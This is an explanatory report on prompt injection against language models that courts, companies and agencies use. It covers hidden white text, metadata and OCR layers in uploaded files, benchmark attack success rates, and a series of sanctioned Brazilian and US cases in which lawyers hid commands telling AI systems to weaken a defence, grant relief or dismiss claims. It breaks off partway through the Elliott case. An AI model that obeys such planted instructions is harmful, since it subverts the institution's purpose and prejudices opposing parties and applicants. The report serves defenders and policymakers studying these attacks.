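# Attacker-steered language models in courts, companies and public agencies

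## How institutions use language models, and who can steer them

Language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are computer systems that produce text by predicting what comes after the text they have received. Courts, companies and public agencies now use them to summarise filings, rank applications, draft letters and recommend decisions. Many of the documents these models read come from outside the institution, often from people with a stake in the outcome, such as litigants, grant applicants and bidders for contracts. What these people write can change the model's output. In prompt injection, someone does this deliberately by putting instructions into the text a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its assigned task.

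A prompt is all the text a model receives for one task. In an institution, it usually contains standing instructions that the institution wrote, the employee's request, and the documents for the task, in one continuous run of text. The employee's request may be the smallest part. Many systems add retrieval (also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), in which software searches a collection, such as past decisions or a policy manual, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email, query a database or change a record. Decision support is model output, such as a summary, score, ranking or recommendation, that an official or employee uses when deciding.

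An attacker is anyone who writes or alters material to steer the model against the institution's purpose. Attackers need no hacking skill, and a job applicant can be one. Untrusted content is text, images or file data that the institution did not write and has not verified. Most of a typical case file is untrusted in this sense, even the parts that were written honestly.

### One application, from upload to record

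In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies to a state agency for a disability benefit and uploads a form, a doctor's letter and two bank statements as PDFs.

1. Upload. The agency's portal stores the files. The applicant controls everything in them, including parts nobody normally looks at, such as the title and author fields. The doctor and the bank wrote some of the text, but she could have altered it before uploading.
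2. Text extraction. Software pulls the text out of each PDF and converts scanned pages into characters. The model then works from the extracted text, while the official sees the page as it appears on screen. The two can differ. Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but an ordinary reader does not see. The applicant writes to this stage through her files, and the software's supplier controls how it works.
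3. Prompt. A program joins the agency's instructions, the extracted text and any retrieved passages. Agency staff and the supplier write the instructions. Anyone who can edit the policy manual or the old case notes also writes here, and so do earlier applicants if their statements sit in the searchable collection.
4. Model output. The model produces a summary and perhaps a recommendation on eligibility. Nobody types into this stage, though the supplier can change the model with an update.
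5. Official's review. The official reads the summary, opens the originals if time allows, and corrects what looks wrong.
6. Entry in the record. The official saves the result to the case file, or an agent does so. Anyone with write access to the record can change it afterwards.

The applicant never had access to a chat window, but her words reached the model at step 3. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the instruction arrives in a document, email, web page or record. It can work because, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, language models do not separate instructions from other data. Step 6 is important because once the summary is in the file, it reads like the agency's own writing, and little would alert the next official, or the next model that retrieves it, to the applicant's influence.

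### A court, an office and an agency

Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) makes the final rulings on federal law, except on constitutional questions. According to STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), its 33 judges received 508,666 cases in 2025, and the court issued 781,783 decisions. That is roughly 95 decisions per judge per day over 250 working days, though auxiliary judges and staff share the work. The court built its own generative AI system, STJ Logos, and trained more than a thousand employees to use it. Correio Braziliense's *Presidente do STJ explica como uso de IA pode contribuir na eficiência* (2025) reported over 90,000 uses in the first three months. Staff can ask Logos questions about a case file in ordinary language. The system also helps judges prepare case reports and draft decisions, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso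 de inteligência artificial*. Much of the case-file text that Logos processes comes from the parties.

An office assistant draws on a wider range of material. Google's Gemini Enterprise, for instance, answers employees' questions by searching the company's documents, calendars and mail. It retrieves passages that seem relevant, but the employee sees only the question and the answer. Some of those passages may come from outsiders, since anyone can send an email and many people can share a document or a calendar invitation. Help Net Security describes a demonstration called GeminiJack, in which instructions in a shared document or calendar entry made the search system send data outside the company. Google has since changed the design.

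New York State's IT office built AI Pro, a general assistant for state employees, on Google's Gemini. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the governor announced its expansion from a pilot of 1,200 people in eight agencies to the whole workforce of more than 100,000. The state describes AI Pro as a training tool, but pilot users drafted memos, summarised documents and processed agency work with it. Because it is not a case-management system, case details reach it when an employee enters them. Every prompt passes through Google's infrastructure, and Sofi found no limits in the public announcements on what Google may do with the contents.

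Other states use language models closer to the decision itself. In NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), chief information officers (CIOs), who run state IT, described public chatbots for licensing, permitting, unemployment and benefits inquiries. Some also use generative AI to analyse bids from suppliers, who write them to win contracts.

### How common this is

The same survey, by NASCIO, the association of state CIOs, is the source of the most quoted adoption figure for American state government. In the summer of 2025, 51 CIOs from states and territories responded, and 82 percent said that employees in their organisation use generative AI tools in their daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The figure is a share of CIOs, not of employees, and it covers only the IT organisation, where one would expect such tools to arrive first. Sofi misdates the figure to late 2024.

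Of the same CIOs, 90 percent had pilot projects and 71 percent were training employees, but only 25 percent had dedicated funding. NASCIO (2026) lists human services, health, tax and law enforcement among the state functions with AI in production, and includes "shadow" use by employees without approval among the challenges. By November 2026 states had created many AI leadership posts, but another NASCIO survey found that many of them lack staff, funding and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026).

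Several of the 2026 figures on AI use in American government come from companies that sell software to it, and they differ. Appian (2026) commissioned a survey of 2,000 public-sector workers, of whom only 6 percent said that AI had not yet entered their agency's processes; 45 percent reported it in production for investigations, compliance and case management. NEOGOV (2026) surveyed more than 4,200 people in city, county and state agencies and found 21 percent of agencies actively using AI. Some of the gap probably comes from who answered and some from what "using" means. None of these figures isolates language models. *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) describes a more relevant survey, released by Google, of 250 federal IT leaders and influencers: 54 percent said they automate document and data processing with AI, and 34 percent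 use it for decision support in tasks such as fraud detection.

Brazil's courts offer better evidence, because the body that administers them asked judges directly. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) sent questionnaires to 1,041 of the country's roughly 19,000 judges. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that 84 percent use AI at work, compared with 13.3 percent in 2024, though a different sample or question may explain part of the rise. Among the users, 67.3 percent draft documents with it, 66.1 percent summarise case files, and 97.1 percent say they always review the output. Judges would be likely to say this even if they did not always do so.

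Official projects account for only part of the AI that courts use. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts. The council collected the data over two weeks in November 2025, according to CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). But judges also use Gemini (59.8 percent) and ChatGPT (56.4 percent), and 58.6 percent pay for a subscription themselves. The protections a court builds into its own system don't cover a petition that a judge uploads to a private account. This is presumably why CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), on hidden commands, covers AI that courts use as well as AI they build or buy. Of the judges who use AI, 62.1 percent never disclose it in their documents, so the parties mostly don't know.

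### Who would want to steer the output

The attackers differ less in technical skill than in what they can write to.

| Attacker | What they want | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Party to a case | A favourable summary or draft ruling | Their own petitions and exhibits |
| Applicant | Approval, or a higher place in a ranking | Forms, CVs and attachments |
| Supplier | A contract, or data and influence if it runs the AI system | Bids and invoices as a bidder; instructions, extraction software and model updates as an operator |
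| Outside criminal or state-backed group | Data, money, network access, disruption | Email, shared files, calendar invitations, public web pages, stolen accounts |
| Insider | Money, a favour for someone, revenge | Internal files, reference collections, sometimes the standing instructions and the logs |

There is direct evidence that parties to court cases have tried to steer a court's language model. The STJ ordered a police inquiry in May 2026 after its technicians found petitions with hidden commands, which the court says its safeguards neutralised, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026). Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* reports that a later scan of almost 6 million filings confirmed 40 cases. Neither report describes a ruling that changed because of a hidden command.

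The evidence on outside criminals is thinner. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), written for American state and local governments, cites public reporting that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal information and gain access to systems. It calls the threat "likely" to be growing, and supports this with reasoning rather than a count of victims. The Irish National Cyber Security Centre's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) distinguishes well-funded state-aligned groups from criminals, who mostly want money, and from hacktivists, who act on ideology. It also treats suppliers as a route for attack, since an honest vendor with a compromised system exposes every agency that depends on it.

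Insiders can steer a model most easily, because they can already write to files and collections that an outsider has to reach through a document. NCSC-IE tells public bodies to consider insiders alongside external attackers. It also counts employees' unauthorised use of AI tools as an insider threat, even when they mean no harm. This report does not count such employees as attackers, but an attacker's document may well end up in the unapproved tools they use.

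The table gives each attacker's minimum reach. An applicant who can only write text has no direct access to the agency's database. But if an agent with its own database login reads the text and the injection works, the applicant can use the agent's access. NCSC-IE notes that agents often hold elevated credentials and connect to databases and operational tools.

### Steering, error and misuse

Models also fail without an attacker. The best-known failure is the invented citation, usually called a hallucination, in which a model predicts text that looks right but refers to a judgment that does not exist. Misuse is a separate problem in which the user is at fault, either for giving the model a task it cannot do reliably or for treating its answer as proof.

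A Brazilian criminal case involved both error and misuse. Police in São Paulo state used the AI services Gemini and Perplexity to analyse a video of an argument at a football match, and their report concluded that the accused had used a racist insult. The official forensic laboratory analysed the audio and did not find the insult, but prosecutors still based the charge on the AI report. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) excluded the report from evidence (Jeronymo, 2026, *STJ rejeita uso de inteligência artificial como prova em ação penal*). The judge doubted that such a tool was reliable enough to support a criminal charge, citing the risk of hallucination. He did not object to how the police had obtained the report.

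A reader often cannot tell from a single bad output which of these happened. If a summary omits the main weakness in a claim, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or the claimant may have steered it. Steering tends to leave a cause in the input that someone can find, and the result favours whoever put it there. If the summary changes when a clerk removes a passage unrelated to the claim, that passage needs explaining. Checking only the output will catch many invented citations, but it can miss a summary that leaves out the damaging facts when every sentence in it is true.

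Institutions seem to worry more about accidents than about attacks. In the CNJ questionnaire, 87.5 percent of judges named hallucination as a risk and 50.6 percent named leaks of confidential information; Veja's account of their concerns does not mention manipulation by the parties. MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments* reports that 44 percent of 810 public-sector IT staff surveyed in the United States and Britain said AI-related security incidents had increased over the past year, but that figure does not separate attacks from accidents.

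The definition has a grey area. A well-written brief is supposed to influence whoever reads it, so the lawyer has done nothing wrong if it influences a model too. An instruction in invisible type, addressed to the software and meant to escape the judge's notice, is plainly an attack. A CV that openly repeats the wording of the job advertisement, because the applicant guesses that a machine will read it first, is harder to classify. The definition depends on the institution's purpose, so an employer that has never said what its ranking is supposed to measure will have trouble saying whether anyone has subverted it.

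## How text in a document becomes an instruction

The benefits agency's software converts the assembled prompt into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is most likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. No separate component distinguishes instructions to follow from material to read.

Developers insert markers to show where the agency's instructions end and the employee's request begins. But the markers are also tokens, and they work only because the developer has trained the model to favour what follows one marker over what follows another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's flagship model, describes training the model against a program that plays the attacker. The company wanted to strengthen the model's resistance to malicious instructions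 without making it worse at legitimate work. Training of this kind produces a strong tendency, but wording unlike the training examples may still overcome it.

A developer can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because employees sometimes need it to follow them. An official may ask it to apply the policy manual, which arrives through retrieval and consists largely of instructions. A petition, however, ends by asking the court to do something, and a good summary has to report that request without carrying it out. Whether the model should follow an instruction or report it depends on who wrote it and what the employee wanted, and the model often can't tell either from the wording alone.

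The idea of attacking language models through documents dates from 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described planting an instruction in content that a model would later retrieve, as Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues recount in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026).

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites that store their data in a database. Many of these databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with blanks in it and the visitor's entries separately, so the database never interprets an entry as a command.

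In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. He grants that in both, something that looks like data ends up acting as an instruction. But a database handles data and instructions differently, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction built in. Training the model to favour certain instructions, marking untrusted passages and searching for attacks are all attempts to add one. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

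Partial measures can still help a lot. In a test cited by Breitinger and colleagues, marking the untrusted text cut the attack success rate from over 50 percent to below 2 percent. But an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, whereas knowing that a query is parameterised doesn't help an attacker.

David C prefers a different comparison, the confused deputy. This is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises institutions to limit what a successful attack could do, and perhaps not to use a model at all where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions", but on David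 C's account language models never had that boundary.

David C's argument is about what can be guaranteed, and it leaves open how often attacks work. If a developer trained a model until attacks almost never succeeded, the missing boundary between instructions and data would matter little for most documents, but it would still matter where the stakes are high or the attacker can keep trying. David C also worries about timing. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on databases but few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Institutions are now building language models into their software in much the same way.

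### How the official and the model come to read different documents

An applicant's PDF typically stores characters along with their position, font, size and colour, which the viewer uses to draw the page that the official sees. Text extraction keeps the characters and usually discards the rest. The model therefore receives white letters on a white page, or a line too small to notice on screen, as ordinary text, even though the official doesn't see them.

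Breitinger and colleagues call this kind of difference a perception gap. They wrote about investigators who use models to examine seized devices, but their scheme applies to any office that receives files. The table adapts it to an official who views pages on a screen.

| What the file contains | Official | Model given extracted text | Model given images of the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Sees it | Receives it | Receives it |
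| Text in the background colour | Does not see it | Receives it | Does not receive it |
| Metadata, such as title and author fields | Rarely looks | Receives it if the software extracts it | Does not receive it |
| Words inside a picture | Sees them | Receives them only after text recognition | Receives them |
| Very faint words inside a picture | Probably misses them | Depends on text recognition | May receive them |

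Scanning software that uses text recognition (OCR) often stores the recognised characters as an invisible layer over the picture so that people can search the file. Finding such a layer is therefore not evidence of an attack. But the official reads the picture while the model may read the layer, and the file format does not require the two to match. They can differ because of recognition errors alone.

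Some characters are invisible, some look identical to others, and a font can display one letter where the file stores another. Research cited by Breitinger and colleagues shows that invisible characters and altered fonts can give a model text that a human reader does not see.

A model can also miss content that a person reading the file would see. If a letter is stamped "superseded" and the stamp is an image, a model working from extracted text doesn't receive it. If a file is too long for the model, some software cuts it without warning. In both cases, the summary can omit a damaging fact even though the file contains no instructions.

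The gaps between what the model receives and what a person sees therefore depend on the institution's own software. Turning on text recognition lets the model receive the stamp, but also any faint text that someone placed in a picture. An official will find white letters immediately if she reads the extracted text, but not if she reads only the displayed page, however carefully. If nobody opens the originals, an attacker may not need to hide anything. Breitinger and colleagues steered their own test system with notes in plain text.

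### Commands, false claims and slanted arguments

To get a favourable recommendation, the disability applicant could add a line telling the model what to recommend, submit a doctor's letter reporting a test that nobody carried out, or describe her worst days at length and leave out the good ones.

The attacker puts an explicit command to the model in the document. David C gives the example of a CV containing a hidden command for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Commands to a model have no ordinary purpose in a CV or a medical file, so an official who finds one has good reason to suspect an attack.

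The invented test result in the letter is a false claim. The model does its assigned task properly but on the wrong facts, and an official who trusted the letter would make the same mistake. Defences that look for commands miss the claim because the letter contains no commands. Breitinger and colleagues describe a detector that adds its own instruction to the input and raises an alarm if the document overrides it, which an invented test result does not do. The agency has to check the claim against something outside the letter, for instance by calling the doctor.

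Planted claims don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton, who planted comments in code saying that someone had already audited it. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. This is encouraging, but those models could judge the code directly. A model that summarises a medical file usually has nothing comparable to check a test result against.

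Commands and claims can also be hard to tell apart. If a note states that someone has verified a file as irrelevant, a human would see a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. Breitinger and colleagues argue that a defender cannot tell from the content alone whether a model will treat such a note as a claim or an order, and so doesn't know which countermeasure applies.

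No feature of the wording marks the point where advocacy becomes manipulation. An advocate's usual choices of emphasis, order and tone are at the harmless end, and courts accept them because the other side can answer. The account of the applicant's worst days contains no command and perhaps no false sentence. True evidence in a misleading context, such as a genuine receipt that someone plants to support a false alibi, is closer to an outright lie.

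A model may still respond to slant differently from a judge. If it gives extra weight to length or a confident tone, an ordinary brief gains an advantage unrelated to the strength of its arguments. This risk matters most where models grade or rank. One rough test of whether a technique is legitimate is whether the author would mind the judge noticing it. A lawyer who repeats her best point in the conclusion would not mind, but she probably would if she repeated it forty times in an appendix that she expected only software to read. A benefits application usually has no opposing party to point out omissions, so the agency has to look for them itself.

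### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that produce the attacker's intended result. For recommendations and rankings, the rate must be compared with a no-attack baseline, because models sometimes give the attacker's preferred answer anyway.

In a hypothetical set of 200 applications that an agency ought to refuse, a model recommends approving 12 (6 percent) when the files contain no planted text and 42 (21 percent) when every file contains it. The planted text adds 30 approvals, an increase of 15 percentage points. Reporting a 21 percent success rate for the attacker would include mistakes the model makes without planted text. If the original 12 stay approved, the planted text changes 30 of the other 188 recommendations, or about 16 percent.

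According to Breitinger and colleagues, Liu and colleagues formalised a success measure with such a baseline in 2024. Breitinger and colleagues add that models sometimes report files that do not exist in the evidence. A test without a baseline could count such an error as a success for the attacker. The raw success rate is close enough when the attacker wants something a model would almost never do without the attack, such as emailing a case file to a stranger.

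### How often attacks on current models succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs competitions in which people try to plant instructions where an agent will read them. Its benchmark reuses attacks from those competitions, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish results on it. OpenAI describes a version with 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use other tools or operate a computer. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as stealing data, destroying it or moving money without authorisation.

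Attackers given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, compared with 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which show attackers succeeding in 0.2 percent of cases on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model from another developer in that comparison, at 16.5 percent.

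Anthropic reported a rate of 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI reported 27.0 percent, so the two tests evidently differed. Both tested Sol, however, which allows a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. Opus 5 still comes out ahead of Astra, but the margin is less certain than the fourfold difference between their reported rates suggests.

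Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as more resistant. The system card also reports that Opus 5.5, running without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, so resistance to text planted by a third party evidently does not guarantee resistance to a malicious user.

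An office that summarises thousands of files may choose a cheaper model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matches frontier models against attackers who adapt, but does worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Gray Swan's work is only partly independent of the companies it tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), its paper on the public competition, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from British and American government institutes. The benchmark measures harmful actions by agents, so a court that only wants summaries cannot read 2.0 percent as the chance that a petition will bias one. The figure also does not cover false claims.

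The benchmark reuses existing attacks, so nobody rewrites an attack after it fails against the new model. OpenAI's internal test uses an automated attacker instead. Instructions planted in third-party content succeeded against Astra in 0.21 percent of tries, down from 3.77 percent for Sol. However, OpenAI trained Astra with the same general method, so the test may mostly measure resistance to attacks like those used in training. Attacks that a user typed directly succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks in outside content were thus roughly 75 times as likely to work against Sol, and courts and agencies mostly process outside content.

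OpenAI also gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none. The company had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Could attackers adapt? | Success rate | Source |
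|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, OpenAI's results | 15 | No | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, OpenAI's results | 15 | No | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's results | 1 | No | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's results | 15 | No | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, Anthropic's results | 15 | No | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
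| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions | Average per query | Automated attacker, similar to the one used in training | 0.21% | OpenAI |

Older results show how much persistence can matter. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a section on adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

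If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. A single-attempt success rate of 17.8 percent would then rise to 98 percent after 20 attempts. The measured rate was well below that even after 200 attempts, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

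The single-attempt rate may understate the risk to a court, because a litigant who normally files a petition only once may still be able to test an attack beforehand. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product comes with the same prompts for every customer, so an attacker can study it before any investigation begins. A standard product for courts or recruiters would have the same weakness.

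An attack's success also depends on where the model is used and what safeguards surround it. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a web browser, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5 percent with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports browser figures for Opus 5 of 3.7 percent without safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with them. A ranking of models in one setting may not hold in another. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards, at 0.93 percent, but worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 5.9 percent within 15 attempts.

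Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it does not show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent of scenarios at 95 percent confidence. Real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers also choose their methods after seeing the defences. And an agency that builds its own tool on Opus 5 does not automatically get the safeguards Anthropic used in the browser test, so 3.7 percent is the more relevant starting point for it.

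## Hidden instructions in court filings

By early October 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States had sanctioned lawyers or litigants in at least eight matters for hiding instructions to AI in their filings. None of the reports on these cases shows that the hidden text changed a ruling.

In November 2025 Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, raised the possibility that litigants would start planting hidden instructions in court filings and said he hoped he would be wrong, according to lawyers at Jones Walker writing on Mondaq. On 5 May 2026 the intelligence centre of Brazil's Minas Gerais state courts, which advises judges, warned them about the technique in CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) and described rulings on it as scarce. A week later, a labour judge in the state of Pará issued the ruling that other courts now cite.

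### Parauapebas

A farm machinery operator sued his employer in the labour court of Parauapebas for overtime and other payments (case number 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130). On 12 May 2026 the judge granted part of his claim and fined his two lawyers for typing an instruction to AI systems in white letters on the white page of the petition that opened the case. Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of a state bar association, writes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the lawyers instructed any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever else it was asked to do.

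In Brazilian procedure, the defendant contests the petition, so the most natural target was a tool that the employer's lawyer might use to draft a defence. The judge, quoted in TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, named two possible targets, the opposing party's AI and the court's own AI, which might have produced a compromised draft judgment. Several English-language accounts mention only the court. Mondaq's *Sneaky Blinders* presents the text as an attempt to deceive the court, and Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that it targeted a court's AI system. The omission matters because screening what reaches the court's model would not protect a small employer whose lawyer pastes the petition into a chatbot.

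The command is not known to have affected any model. TNOnline reports that Galileu, the AI system shared by Brazil's labour courts, raised an alert and blocked the passage. Sagin credits the judge, who changed the font colour to make the text readable. Both accounts can be true if the alert came first. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino support that order of events in their article on the case in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026). By their account of the judgment, the text came to light while the court was processing the petition with Galileu. The employer never filed a defence, so the command had none to weaken.

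The fine was about R$84,250, which was 10 percent of the R$842,500 claim and half the legal maximum. The judge made the two lawyers jointly liable and reported them to the bar association, which provisionally suspended them for 30 days, according to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026).

Brazil's code of civil procedure normally exempts lawyers from this kind of fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge set the exemption aside, reasoning that only the lawyers could have written the petition, that their client had neither the knowledge nor the access to do it, and that sabotaging the court is not part of representing a client. Ramos Neto and his co-authors regard this as a forced application of rules that predate the technology, and as a sign that Brazilian law needs better ones. The judge also held that the lawyers completed the offence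 when they filed the document, whether or not a model ever read it. He considered the lack of harm only when setting the amount of the fine.

### São Paulo, Rondônia and Bahia

The São Paulo state court found hidden text in petitions that one lawyer had filed in Campinas and in the state capital. The text was plainly aimed at a court, because it told an AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant, which only a court can do. Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* reports that the petitions followed a standard form and showed signs of predatory litigation, the mass filing of abusive claims. Judges found the text while using AI tools under supervision. One judge rejected the claims, fined the lawyer ten times the monthly minimum wage (about R$16,200) and sent the case to prosecutors and to the bar associations of two states.

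The example command in the Minas Gerais note of 5 May makes the same three requests in the same order. Either the example was based on one of these petitions or lawyers were already passing the wording to one another. Standard forms would help it spread, because one template can put the same line into every case a firm files.

Defendants have also hidden instructions in their filings. In a São Paulo labour case, two lawyers ended their defence with hidden text telling the reader's AI to draft a judgment dismissing the claim. The city's 9th Labour Court fined them ten minimum wages, Estado de Minas reports.

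In June the bar association of Rondônia, another Amazonian state, provisionally suspended a lawyer after a judge described hidden commands in a petition. According to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026), the bar acted before it had received the court's formal notice, citing the gravity of the facts and the public attention. The lawyer was still under investigation, so the allegation remained unproven. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), a short machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that in July Galileu detected hidden text in a filing in Salvador and the labour court of Bahia fined the lawyer.

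### Brazil's two highest courts

The STJ opened an administrative inquiry on 20 May alongside the police inquiry. Correio Braziliense reports that the court's president, Herman Benjamin, said the court had built STJ Logos with specific commands that stop these tricks from working. If those commands are instructions to the model, they cannot guarantee that the tricks will fail. The court also mentioned layers of security but did not describe them. Neither Correio Braziliense nor GZH reports any test of the claim.

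That same week, lawyers from Brasília went to the offices of four STJ judges with a list of 11 criminal cases that the court had already decided, according to the news site g1, as cited by GZH. The lawyers said the files showed signs of hidden commands. They gave the court the page numbers and also complained to the National Council of Justice.

Of the reported cases, these 11 come closest to possible successes. GZH does not say whether Logos or any other model processed the filings, or whether the party who hid the text won. Benjamin may well be right that Logos ignores such commands, since a model can ignore a command without alerting anyone. But outsiders identified these cases after judgment, so if any safeguards worked at the time, they evidently did not lead to a public sanction.

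In September two STJ panels acted on hidden instructions on the same day. The Sixth Panel found an instruction to read a criminal appeal in the defence's favour and notified the bar and federal prosecutors, according to an Estado de Minas article that also promotes a company's detector for hidden text. The Second Panel fined a municipality 10 percent of the value of its case for litigating in bad faith, because the appeal its attorney signed contained a command in white type. The attacker in this case was a public body, and the fine fell on the client, and so on local taxpayers, whereas in Parauapebas the judge made the lawyers pay.

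The Supreme Federal Court (STF), the final court on constitutional questions, detected its first case that month. Its technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that each passage ran to more than 400 words, set out arguments for hearing and granting the appeal, and suggested the outcome. Much of this was ordinary argument that the lawyer could have made in visible text, but because he hid it, his opponent could not answer it and the judge could not weigh it.

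The lawyer admitted what he had done and said that his client had not known. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his point. Voting opened on 25 September, and Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin said that he does not use AI in his analysis. If so, there was no model in his office for the text to steer.

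Five days later Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000 for hidden text in a filing defending a man charged over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings. Bernardes (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*, reports that the court's security system found the text in the page header. Estado de Minas names the system as Maria Shield, part of the court's AI platform. The text directed the model to refuse every command. The court's technicians classified it as a possible attempt to get round safeguards or override the system's instructions. But a model that followed it literally would have stopped working, which might have inconvenienced the court or an opponent, though it is hard to see how it would have helped the defendant.

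This lawyer denied inserting anything and said he had only filed a finished document that a colleague gave him, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026). Moraes did not accept this explanation, but it is possible, because a lawyer who starts from a downloaded template or someone else's draft can copy hidden text without seeing it. Holding the person who signs responsible gives lawyers a good reason to check their files, but it sometimes punishes one who did not know. The Minas Gerais note suggests that a judge first ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt, because this type of fine requires a prior warning. Asking would also give an honest lawyer a chance to check.

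### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. In late July 2026 he filed a motion asking the court to rule in his favour by default. He put tiny white text at the top and bottom of the motion, instructing any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's earlier refusal.

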